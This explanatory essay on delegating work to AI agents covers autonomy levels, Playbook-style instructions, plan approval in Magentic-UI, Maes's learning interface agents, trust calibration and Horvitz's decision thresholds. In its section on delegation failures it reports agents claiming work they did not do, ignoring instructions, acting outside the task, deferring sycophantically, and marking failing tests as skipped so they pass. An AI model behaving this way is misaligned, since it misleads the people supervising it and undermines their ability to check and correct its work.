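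Their deeper objection concerns interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other's work. A scale that runs from person to machine suggests a fixed amount of work, with the machine doing a larger share at each step. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it. The owner of a household robot, for example, has the new work of setting its goals, checking its progress and correcting it. Park and colleagues found something similar among developers, who had a lot of reviewing to do because agents wrote most of their code. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems: when technology makes work easier, people use the gain to demand more or faster work. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits this well.

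The board's report prompted the essay, and the task force had drawn on earlier work by Woods, who co-wrote the essay, so the essay is not independent support for the report. Its argument relies more on examples and earlier literature than on new measurements. Its criticism that levels give designers too little guidance also applies to the alternative, because telling a designer to support teamwork does not specify what the agent should report or when. Bradshaw and colleagues left their constructive proposals to a later article.

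### How far can levels be defended?

A defender of levels can accept much of this. The task force blamed popular misreadings of Sheridan's scale for the roadmaps. Twelve years earlier, Parasuraman and colleagues had replaced the single number with a four-stage model, and they judged a design mainly by its effects on the person using it. The criticism that levels describe only the machine therefore applies to the military roadmaps but not to the four-stage model.

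Levels also help researchers specify what they varied. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared degrees of automation in a dynamic control task instead of giving the whole task to either the person or the machine. One argument for intermediate levels was that operators would keep better track of events if they still had something to do. Without some ordering of levels, it would also be hard to state the finding that people tend to miss more failures at higher levels of automation.

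Levels are useful to regulators because a rule that applies from a certain level upward is easier to write than one based on a separate analysis of every function. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, cites the standard levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

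The defence of levels is weaker on whether they predict how people perform. David Kaber, one of Hancock's co-authors, examined the evidence critically, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of what he wrote, including that research should move away from artificial laboratory tasks and that models based on how people process information may not describe operators of complex systems. In their view, the result is a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what people do. Levels therefore remain a reasonable way to describe who does what for one function at one time, but they are a much less reliable basis for predicting how a control room, or a programmer with several agents, will cope.

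### Levels for AI agents

Several groups have since proposed levels for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define them by the role of the user, who may be a person or another agent. They argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and not let it rise automatically with its capability. Their example keeps the model, its tools and the computer it works on the same and varies only how the agent responds to a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

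| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | How the user can change the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the research | Runs the work herself and approves any action the agent suggests |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares a plan with the user, for instance reading reports while she analyses data | Edits the agent's work or takes over any part of it |
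| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Pauses it, comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a login or is about to do something important | Approves or refuses, and can set beforehand what needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | Does the research and writes the report alone | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

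Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. Before writing the report, an L3 agent may ask the user what she wants from it, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. Based on public versions from June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4.

The role name "consultant" can cause confusion because two scales apply it to different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, also includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant, at level 2, and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. Morris and colleagues also expect higher levels of autonomy to come with more capable AI, whereas Feng and colleagues want to separate autonomy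 from capability.

The user-role scale avoids some of the older objections. It accounts for the person by defining each level by the user's role, and Feng and colleagues list the controls the user must have at each one. They also say that more autonomy does not make a better agent, which should discourage people from using the scale as a roadmap. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

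It does less well against the objection that one system can be at several levels at once. A developer in Park and colleagues' study might, within a 40-minute session, plan with the agent like a collaborator, leave it alone like an observer, request changes like a consultant, and repair something by hand like a collaborator again. The controls don't always match the roles either. If a programmer turns off permission prompts, her agent asks for almost nothing, which suggests L4 or L5, but she can still interrupt it and edit its files, which Feng and colleagues associate with L2. Users can change such settings between sessions, so a level describes a way of using a coding agent better than it describes the product.

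Feng and colleagues partly address this by proposing *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, and the agent could still work at lower levels some of the time. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. This also addresses Bradshaw and colleagues' point that autonomy depends on context, although developers who update their agents often would need many renewals.

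Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, she gives approvals in the next round, then answers consultations, and keeps adding help until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level.

This procedure brings back the confusion between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A weak agent may fail the first round because it gets stuck. A capable agent may also fail it because its developers told it to wait for approval and nobody is there to give it. If both succeed once the evaluator starts answering, both count as L4. The level therefore doesn't distinguish the agent that needed her help from the one that was only told to ask for it, though her notes might.

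A level is also a rough guide to risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. This is a sensible default, since fewer people are checking the agent's actions at those levels. But Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that can do so only after a user approves. They argue that the two agents pose similar risks if one simple approval is enough. An assessor would therefore also need to know what the agent can do after each approval and how likely the person is to refuse.

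## How is a task handed over so that the agent does what was meant?

A level of autonomy sets how much an agent may do before it has to ask, but the agent also needs to know what the job is. A coach can call a complicated play in two or three words because the players have already learned it. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes that people delegate to machines in much the same way. In its design, called Playbook, the supervisor and the machine share a hierarchy in which each task divides into smaller ones, and the supervisor can give instructions at any depth. The paper also redefines a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks, so an aircraft could have wide discretion over its route but none over its target.

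### Five ways to give an instruction

Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, an earlier paper on the same design, distinguished five things a supervisor can give a subordinate. Here they are for an air mission and, by extension, for repairing the faulty discount code.

| What the supervisor gives | Air mission | Discount code | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Destroy this airfield | No order gets the same discount twice | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
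| A full or partial plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Reproduce the fault, repair the function, run the tests | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| A prohibition | Do not fly through this valley | Do not change the payment system | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| A requirement | Meet at this point afterwards | Add a test with two discount codes | Include it, or report that it can't |
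| Priorities | Losing time is better than losing an aircraft | A small repair is better than an elegant one | Choose whatever scores best |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. An agent given only a plan has done what was asked once it finishes the steps, even if the checkout still applies the discount twice. If it is given only a goal, it has to fix the fault, but it might do so by switching off discounts altogether. Supervisors therefore usually need to give both.

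In Miller's prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, the shared hierarchy keeps such instructions short. The supervisor starts by choosing one of three missions, such as airfield denial. The software already has a model of this mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may need to suppress air defences before or during the attack. She has to mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. She can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automated planner. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections.

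If the operator cares how the aircraft fly in, she can open that part of the mission and choose whether they fly in formation or dispersed. The next level down has a take-off followed by one or more legs, each with its own settings. She can continue down to the simple behaviours the aircraft's control software can carry out, or stop at any level and let the planner fill in the rest. If she has chosen targets beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports that no workable plan exists.

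A playbook for software repairs might work similarly. The programmer chooses "fix a fault", which divides into reproducing the fault, finding the cause, repairing it and testing the repair. She has to supply the customer's complaint and the location of the code. She lets the agent decide how to find the cause, but she specifies under "repair" that the payment system must not change and under "test" that the agent must try an order with two discount codes.

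The check for a workable plan carries over less well. A planner can compare distance with fuel before take-off, but nobody knows whether the discount fault lies inside the payment system until the agent has looked. The conflict between her goal and her prohibition only appears during the run, so the agent has to notice it and report back. Miller expected a Playbook for live missions to do this continuously, but his prototype was for planning beforehand. It accepted only plans and requirements. Support for goals and prohibitions needed further work, and priorities were handled by a separate system for sharing radio capacity on a battlefield.

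### Capture the flag

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, set points for robots to travel to, or do both.

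In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened their missions. In the second, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. This fits the idea that a supervisor should be able to choose how much detail to give, but deciding how to delegate adds to the supervisor's workload.

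The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several at once. Flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight. Participants may have had too little time to use the finer controls. If so, flexibility helps less when a supervisor is busier.

RoboFlag is decent evidence that flexible delegation can help one person run a small team in a fast game. It did not test whether a machine understands what the person meant, because programmers had written each play in advance. A robot could still carry out the wrong play, but it did not have to interpret what a play meant.

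### When is it worth delegating?

Calling a play takes a moment, while detailed instructions and a review of the resulting plan take much longer. The supervisor also has to check the work and sometimes repair it. Delegating a job saves her time only if

time to instruct + time to check + (chance of failure × time to put it right) < time to do it herself.

Suppose the programmer could fix the discount fault herself in 30 minutes. If she delegates it, she spends 5 minutes on the instruction and 10 on checking, with a one-in-four chance of a failure that adds 40 minutes. The expected total is 25 minutes, so delegating saves her only 5. If spending 10 minutes on the instruction cuts the chance of failure to one in ten, the expected total is 24 minutes, only one minute less. The more careful instruction would save her much more on a job that comes up every week, because she could reuse it.

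These numbers are invented, and a programmer with other work to do may value her attention more than the agent's running time. But supervising an agent can easily take longer than doing the job oneself. A Reddit user whose complaint opens a 2026 study of delegation failures said it took him several times longer.

A good instruction can also make the agent's work easier to check. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argued that an automated system can't save a person any effort if she has to know everything it is doing and why. What she is told should depend on what she delegated. The programmer who ruled out changes to the payment system mainly needs to know whether the agent changed it, and can skip the list of the forty files it read.

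### Plans in ordinary language

Playbook's shared hierarchy defined what "airfield denial" included. A language-model agent accepts almost any request but has no equivalent to consult, so it has to guess what "sort out the checkout" includes.

One remedy is to have the agent first write a plan for the supervisor to correct. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that does this for tasks involving websites, files and code. If a request looks unclear, the system asks a question before showing a numbered plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan directly, change it by sending a message or ask the system to rewrite it. Work begins only when the user accepts the plan. If the system later decides that the plan no longer fits, it writes a new one and asks for approval again.

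Correcting a plan early takes little time compared with a run that may last for hours. It also lets the user add knowledge the agent lacks. For example, an agent given a clear request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that line of the plan in a few seconds.

Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for the plan because people find it easy to read and edit. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder for most users to follow. However, ordinary language can be vague. In one of their examples, the user wants a spreadsheet file of "the latest papers" on agents that use computers. The plan's two steps are to search an online archive for the phrase "computer-use" and then put each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link into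 the file. The plan doesn't specify how recent "latest" is or how many papers to include, so a user who wanted last week's papers could approve it and the agent could then collect last year's. The median plan also had two steps in three of the four sets of test tasks, so much of the agent's method doesn't appear in the plan.

The measured gains are large, but they don't isolate the benefit of editing a plan. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, with a second language model playing the user. Alone, the system answered 30.3% correctly. This rose to 42.6% with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and to 51.9% with one that had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person.

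The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the system got stuck and answered when the system didn't. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for most of the gain of 21.6 percentage points. The experiments were run in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

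In an hour-long study session, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, all at the same time. Many edited the system's plans before it carried them out, usually to add personal preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan herself. Four said the system followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not taken up their changes.

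Some errors would have been hard to spot in any plan. When the system looked up aquarium prices, it assumed that one participant was not a Washington State resident, but nobody had written this assumption down, so there was nothing to correct. Another participant said she was lenient with the plans because she did not yet know exactly how the system worked. According to Miller, delegation requires a supervisor to know the subordinate's limits and to give more explicit instructions where she doubts its ability.

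### How delegated work goes wrong

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected users' complaints about tasks they had delegated. They defined a delegation failure as a departure from the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the work. This includes solving a problem by rewriting half the program, but not simply being unable to solve it. They developed 23 categories of failure, in seven groups, from 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly in forums about coding agents and language models. A language model then found 6,623 reports of such failures.

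| Group | Typical failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without progress, costs too much or stops early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports work it has not done | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Does things outside the task, or fails to ask before a serious step | 15.7% |
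| Social norms | Sounds too certain or agrees too readily | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check but misses the purpose | 1.9% |

The last group includes a problem that Playbook's distinction between goals and plans makes easy to see. A user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The user had given it a goal and let it choose the means, but had not told it that skipping the tests was forbidden, a rule any programmer would have taken for granted.

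Approving a plan gives little protection against the most common adherence failures. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of all reports, and departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up another 11.5%. Unsuitable plans, such as needlessly complicated ones, made up only 1.8%. Part of the difference may come from users correcting bad plans before they do any harm, and so not reporting them. Still, much of the reported trouble begins after users could have read the plan, in the later part of what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap.

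These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the 23 categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. Participants' unprompted memories were also incomplete. When asked at the start to describe a failure, only 36 participants gave a specific example of the kind the researchers meant, and their examples covered 14 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants reported experiencing failures in all 23 categories.

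Across the survey's categories, participants also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, which suggests that supervisors are more likely to miss them. But participants were judging scenarios, and some had never encountered the failure they rated, so the ratings reflect expectations more than actual detection.

Adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. Models may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if users complained more about other things, and complaints about runaway time and cost did increase. The survey's participants still usually responded by writing better instructions. One now tells the agent not to write any code until they have agreed on the scope, and limits time and repeated attempts. Another states the boundaries of the job explicitly and reads the actual changes instead of the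 agent's summary.

### Does an agent that repeats the plan understand it?

People delegate to each other with instructions as vague as "sort out the checkout". Baum and colleagues attribute this to a shared understanding that people can check by talking. An employee learns what the organisation cares about through training and daily work. A manager who is unsure can ask whether the employee sees why something matters, and correct any misunderstanding. An AI agent, they argue, has no such history, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves afterwards. The supervisor therefore has to write down the reasons that a colleague would have picked up.

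The contrast is a little too sharp. A language model has learned from a great deal of writing by people at work, and it can often explain why a shop should not charge a customer twice. It doesn't know this particular shop, but neither does a contractor on her first morning. People also say they understand instructions when they don't. The argument is stronger on whether someone who explains the reasons well will also act on them. A manager has long experience of how well people do this, and the complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans give her grounds to expect less from an agent.

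Having the agent restate the plan is still useful because it exposes obvious misreadings, such as a search on the wrong website, and keeps the agreed wording in the record that the model receives at each later step. But a restatement can copy an ambiguity instead of resolving it, as the plan for "the latest papers" did, and it leaves out the agent's unstated assumptions. An agent's confirmation is also weak evidence that it understood the task, because it may reflect a habit of agreeing. Of the 17 participants who rated this failure for Mittal and colleagues, 15 had seen an agent defer to them despite evidence that they were wrong.

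Asking about a case the instruction doesn't cover is a harder test. The programmer could ask what the agent will do if the fault is in the payment system. The agent can't answer by repeating her words, and a wrong answer shows her what to add. She would learn even more from a rehearsal. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft instructions in simulations or isolated test runs, and Mittal and colleagues recommend interactive "dry runs" for important or loosely specified tasks. Neither group measured whether this prevents failures.

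Baum and colleagues say the written instruction should include the purposes of the job, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must return to a person. The first three resemble Miller's goals, prohibitions and priorities. In Playbook, the subordinate reports back when it can't comply. Baum's fourth item also covers cases in which the agent could continue but is uncertain or the stakes are high. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's authority should not come from default settings or a general consent form. A programmer's instruction is therefore incomplete if she carefully limits the repair but never checks the permissions her tool came with.

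Even a careful supervisor will leave things out of her instructions because she does not yet know that they matter. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent declines some meetings during the week, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a late request. By Friday, most of the refusals have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group head considers mentoring students one of her main duties, but she had not thought to mention it, and no single refusal would have reminded her. She discovers the omission by looking at the whole week's decisions together, and can then add mentoring to the instructions.

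## How do people come to trust an agent with more?

The head of the research group could have started more cautiously by letting her agent suggest replies, and then allowing it to send them once she had seen it choose well. Pattie Maes and her students at MIT built this kind of gradual delegation into their interface agents in the early 1990s.

*Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, describes two problems she wanted to solve. They were competence (how an agent learns when and how to help) and trust (how a user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it). Maes thought existing methods did poorly on both. An agent that follows the user's own rules depends on the user's skill at writing them. An agent given its knowledge by experts can't adapt, and its user may not know its limits. Each of Maes's agents started with very little knowledge and learned from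 its user.

### How Maes's agents learned

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent and a calendar agent with the same design. Whenever the user deals with a message, the mail agent stores what she did and the situation, including the sender, the other recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether she has replied.

When a new message arrives, the agent measures its distance from each stored case by adding up the differences between them. Some differences count more than others. If the sender has usually determined which folder the user chose, a different sender adds a lot to the distance. The agent then takes the closest few cases, say five, and gives each possible action a score:

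score = sum of (1 ÷ distance) over the close cases in which the user took that action.

It predicts the action with the highest score and calculates its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ 5.

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close cases with that action. Similarly, d₂ and n₂ are the distance and number for cases with any other action. Cases beyond a maximum distance don't count towards n₁ or n₂, and a negative result becomes zero. Confidence is therefore high when the cases that support the prediction are near and numerous, and low when few past cases resemble the new message.

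The user sets two thresholds for each action, "tell-me" and "do-it". The agent does nothing below the tell-me threshold, makes a suggestion between the two, and acts without asking above the do-it threshold, recording what it did. In this invented example, the tell-me threshold is 0.3 for every action, the do-it threshold is 0.8 for filing and 0.95 for deleting, and the maximum distance is 12.

| New message | Five closest cases, with distances | Scores of the two leading actions | Confidence | What the agent does |
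|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from a mailing list | Filed (1, 2, 2), deleted (4, 5) | File 2.00, delete 0.45 | 0.83 | Files it |
| Advertisement from a shop | Deleted (2, 4), filed (3), answered (20, 20) | Delete 0.75, file 0.33 | 0.40 | Suggests deleting it |
| Note from a stranger | Deleted (4), filed (5, 6), answered (20, 20) | File 0.37, delete 0.25 | 0.23 | Nothing |

The user chose a higher do-it threshold for deleting because a deleted message is harder to recover than a misfiled one. Maes left these thresholds to the user's judgement. Horvitz later derived such thresholds from how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

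The confidence formula only compares distances, so a confidence of 0.83 doesn't mean that the agent is right 83% of the time. The user has to learn from experience how often the agent is right at a given confidence. To help with this, Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past predictions, with its confidence in each and whether it had been right. The user could then set the do-it threshold above the confidence of most of the mistakes.

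The agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to the earlier messages that led to it. This explanation was accurate because the agent had calculated the suggestion from those messages, whereas a language model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate. If the user disagreed, she could take a different action, which the agent stored as a new case, or train the agent with a made-up example.

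Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on several months of invented meetings among a professor, her director and her students. Seven agents each learned to predict how one person would respond to invitations, using 32 details of the meeting and that person's schedule. Their first five predictions were close to random. After that, they made far fewer mistakes, and they assigned high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. The mail agent learned to sort messages into folders and mark the ones that needed a reply, but Maes and Kozierok gave no figures for it.

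These tests are evidence of the agents' competence but not of users' trust, because the users were imaginary. The researchers gave each imaginary user a set of preferences and chose the responses to match, so the agents faced more consistent behaviour than real people would show. Maes and Kozierok argued that users would come to understand and trust an agent whose abilities grew gradually, but they had only begun to test this on real people.

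Choosing the thresholds may also be hard for beginners. Schiaffino (2006) asked 42 people whether they would clearly prefer one kind of help to another in some situations, such as a warning to a suggestion. Sixty percent could name such situations. Most of those who couldn't had little experience with such agents, so beginners may be the least able to choose cautious settings, even though they need them more than experienced users do.

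### Shneiderman's objection

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thought designers should work on better controls instead of agents. In 1982 he coined the term *direct manipulation* for software that lets people point at what they want, see the effect of each action at once and undo it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is an edited record of his debates with Maes at two conferences that year.

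His best evidence was a display of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted each one's age against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. His team first took some odd lines of dots for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from the same county who had been brought in on the same day, on the same drugs charge, as a result of police raids. Nobody could have told an agent to find this pattern, because they hadn't known to look for it.

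Shneiderman's deeper concern was that people should understand what their software would do, so that they would accept responsibility for the result. He argued that calling a program intelligent or autonomous encourages people to blame the computer for errors made by its programmers or operators.

Maes replied that this approach no longer suited the software people used. The web was too large and disorderly to fit on a display, it changed all the time, and most of its new users had no training. People also had more to keep track of than they could manage, so they had to delegate. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would not want to do it herself and would leave it to a mechanic as long as the result was satisfactory. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, she accepted that agents would always make mistakes and said that people also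 lose some accuracy when they delegate to another person.

Maes and Shneiderman both conceded points. Maes agreed that an agent needs a good direct-manipulation interface beside it, that users must be able to bypass the agent, and that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Her early prototypes had a cartoon face that looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion. She also said she had concentrated on tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight as long as the part people used stayed predictable, just as a car adjusts its engine while the pedal works as usual.

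Neither Shneiderman nor Maes offered an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task, and Maes observed that they had been studying different problems. Shneiderman mostly worked with professionals and well-organised data, while Maes worked with untrained people and the web. Coding agents share features of both settings. Their users are often professionals who could do the work themselves, like Shneiderman's, but they delegate because there is too much of it, as Maes expected. The agents' mistakes can also do far more harm than a bad recommendation, so Maes's defence of tolerating errors applies to only part of what people now delegate.

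Maes had said that Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which nobody would call intelligent, was a kind of agent. According to the record of their debate, her colleague Alan Wexelblat borrowed it to take pictures during the event. He trusted it without knowing when it would fail, because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the photographs were unusable. Shneiderman thought that he himself, Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer shared the blame.

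### Trust in a simulated plant

Asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could help them. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray had studied that choice in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to keep the milk hot enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it. They could run the pumps and the heater by hand or automatically, and could switch during a run. The researchers made parts of the plant malfunction and asked operators how much they trusted it.

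Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators used the controllers they trusted and did the others' work by hand.

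Muir and Moray also reported that trust was at first based on faith, a belief that the machine would cope with situations the operator had not yet seen, and only later on the machine's dependability and predictability. This finding is less secure, because *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

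Lee and Moray found that trust fell after a fault, then recovered gradually over later runs. They modelled an operator's current trust as depending on her earlier trust, the plant's recent performance and any fault, so one failure could affect her decisions for some time after the plant was working again.

A fall in trust did not always make operators take control, because they also considered how well they could do the job themselves. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used four experiments to study trust and self-confidence together. In a 1994 paper with the same title, Lee and Moray concluded that operators generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when it did not:

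preference for automatic control = trust − self-confidence.

In an invented example, two operators both rate their trust in the automation at 8 out of 10. A fault reduces it to 4, and over the next three runs it recovers to 6, 7 and 7.5. One operator rates her self-confidence at 6.5, so she works by hand while her trust is at 4 and 6, then goes back to automatic control. The other rates his at 3, so he never switches, although he lost just as much trust after the same fault. Real operators also differed in how readily they changed modes. Reliance is a poor measure of trust because a person may leave the automation on out of low confidence in their own ability rather than trust in the automation.

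### Calibrated trust

Trusting a machine more is an improvement only if the machine is capable enough to justify it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Her trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Someone who trusts automation too much may use it where it fails, while too little trust may lead her to do work by hand that the automation would have done better.

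Lee and See add two properties of trust. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. *Specificity* is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole.

Resolution can matter more than getting the average right. Suppose an agent makes 80 small interface changes with a 95% success rate and 20 database changes with a 55% success rate. It fails at 4 of the interface changes and 9 of the database changes, so it succeeds at 87 of the 100 tasks. A programmer who expects 87% has the average right. If she has time to review 20 tasks and picks them at random, she will find two or three of the 13 failures on average. If she knows that the agent is worse at database changes and reviews those instead, she will find nine, assuming she recognises each failure when she sees it.

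### Trusting a language-model agent

With a language-model agent, the programmer may not be able to sort tasks so easily. A customer's complaint that a discount was applied twice might come from a duplicated line of code or from two requests that reach the server almost simultaneously. The complaint would look the same in both cases, but the second fault is much harder to reproduce. Maes's agents had some protection against this, because their confidence was low when a message was unlike any they had stored. A language-model agent may sound equally sure of both repairs, and two thresholds are of little use if the agent's confidence doesn't separate its good work from its bad.

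The plant experiments also depended on operators noticing faults. A failure that nobody notices can't lower trust, and one like the fruit-fly analysis may even raise it. If more serious failures are harder to notice, as participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey expected, supervisors base their trust on a record that omits some of the worst ones, and experience alone won't correct that trust.

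Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence also predicts that people will delegate most readily where they are least able to check the agent's work. The developer who released a feature in Go, a language he barely knew, did not need to trust the agent much, because he had little confidence in his own ability. Experienced developers who repair something by hand because it is quicker trust themselves more than the agent, and they are also the people best able to catch its errors.

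It is less clear how far distrust will spread. Operators in the plant could distrust one pump and keep using another, but a coding agent writes tests, edits databases and explains code through a single conversation. If users treat it as one component, a damaging database change may make them distrust its tests too, even if it writes tests well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found a gap between careful review and careful approval, which gives some reason to expect that users will trust an agent more with some tasks than with others. But people may also approve actions carelessly because the prompts are tedious, in which case the gap would be weak evidence about trust.

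Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience, which fits Maes's expectation that people delegate more over time. The logs don't show whether users give the agent this freedom on the tasks it does best. The interviews and surveys of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether people's trust is calibrated either, because they don't compare each person's trust with the agent's success rate on the same work.

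A new release makes the comparison even harder. In Lee and Moray's model, earlier trust carries over into the present, which makes sense while the machine stays the same. After a release, a year of good results with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one than it seems. Maes raised a related concern in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article, where she warned that people might find it hard to trust an agent that came with knowledge someone else had built in. Users of language-model agents have often been willing to trust them, but they still face this problem, because they did not watch the agent learn and another organisation decides when it changes.

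After each release, a supervisor could lower the agent's permissions and rerun old tasks whose correct results she knows. A small set of tasks would reveal a large drop in ability but could easily miss a modest one. If tasks are independent, an agent that fails one in twenty still has a 36% chance of completing twenty in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Its chance of completing sixty in a row is about 5%, so sixty successes would be stronger evidence that the agent fails less often than that, but only on the kind of task she tested.

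## When should an agent act, ask or wait?

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes be unsure what its supervisor wants. Maes let users set two confidence thresholds for the agent, one for making suggestions and one for acting. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out where such thresholds should lie, given how bad each kind of mistake is for the user. He knew the debate between Maes and Shneiderman and wanted to combine automation with direct manipulation.

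### The decision rule

Suppose the agent repairing the discount code finds the same fault in the gift-card code, which the programmer didn't mention. It can repair that code too, leave it alone or ask her. Horvitz's method gives each outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how good it is for the user. The utilities in this example are invented.

| Agent's choice | She wants the repair | She doesn't want it |
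|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When an agent finds a fault, the worst outcome is a repair the supervisor didn't want, because she has to notice it and undo it. If the agent does nothing, she may have to come back to the fault later. If it asks, she loses a little time whatever her answer.

Let p be the probability that she wants the repair, given everything the agent has seen. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each case is:

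acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

doing nothing = p × u(no act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(no act, unwanted).

Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which acting is better than doing nothing:

p* = [u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] ÷ ([u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted)]).

The threshold is the harm done by an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit lost by not taking a wanted action. In the example, the harm is 0.8 and the lost benefit is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57.

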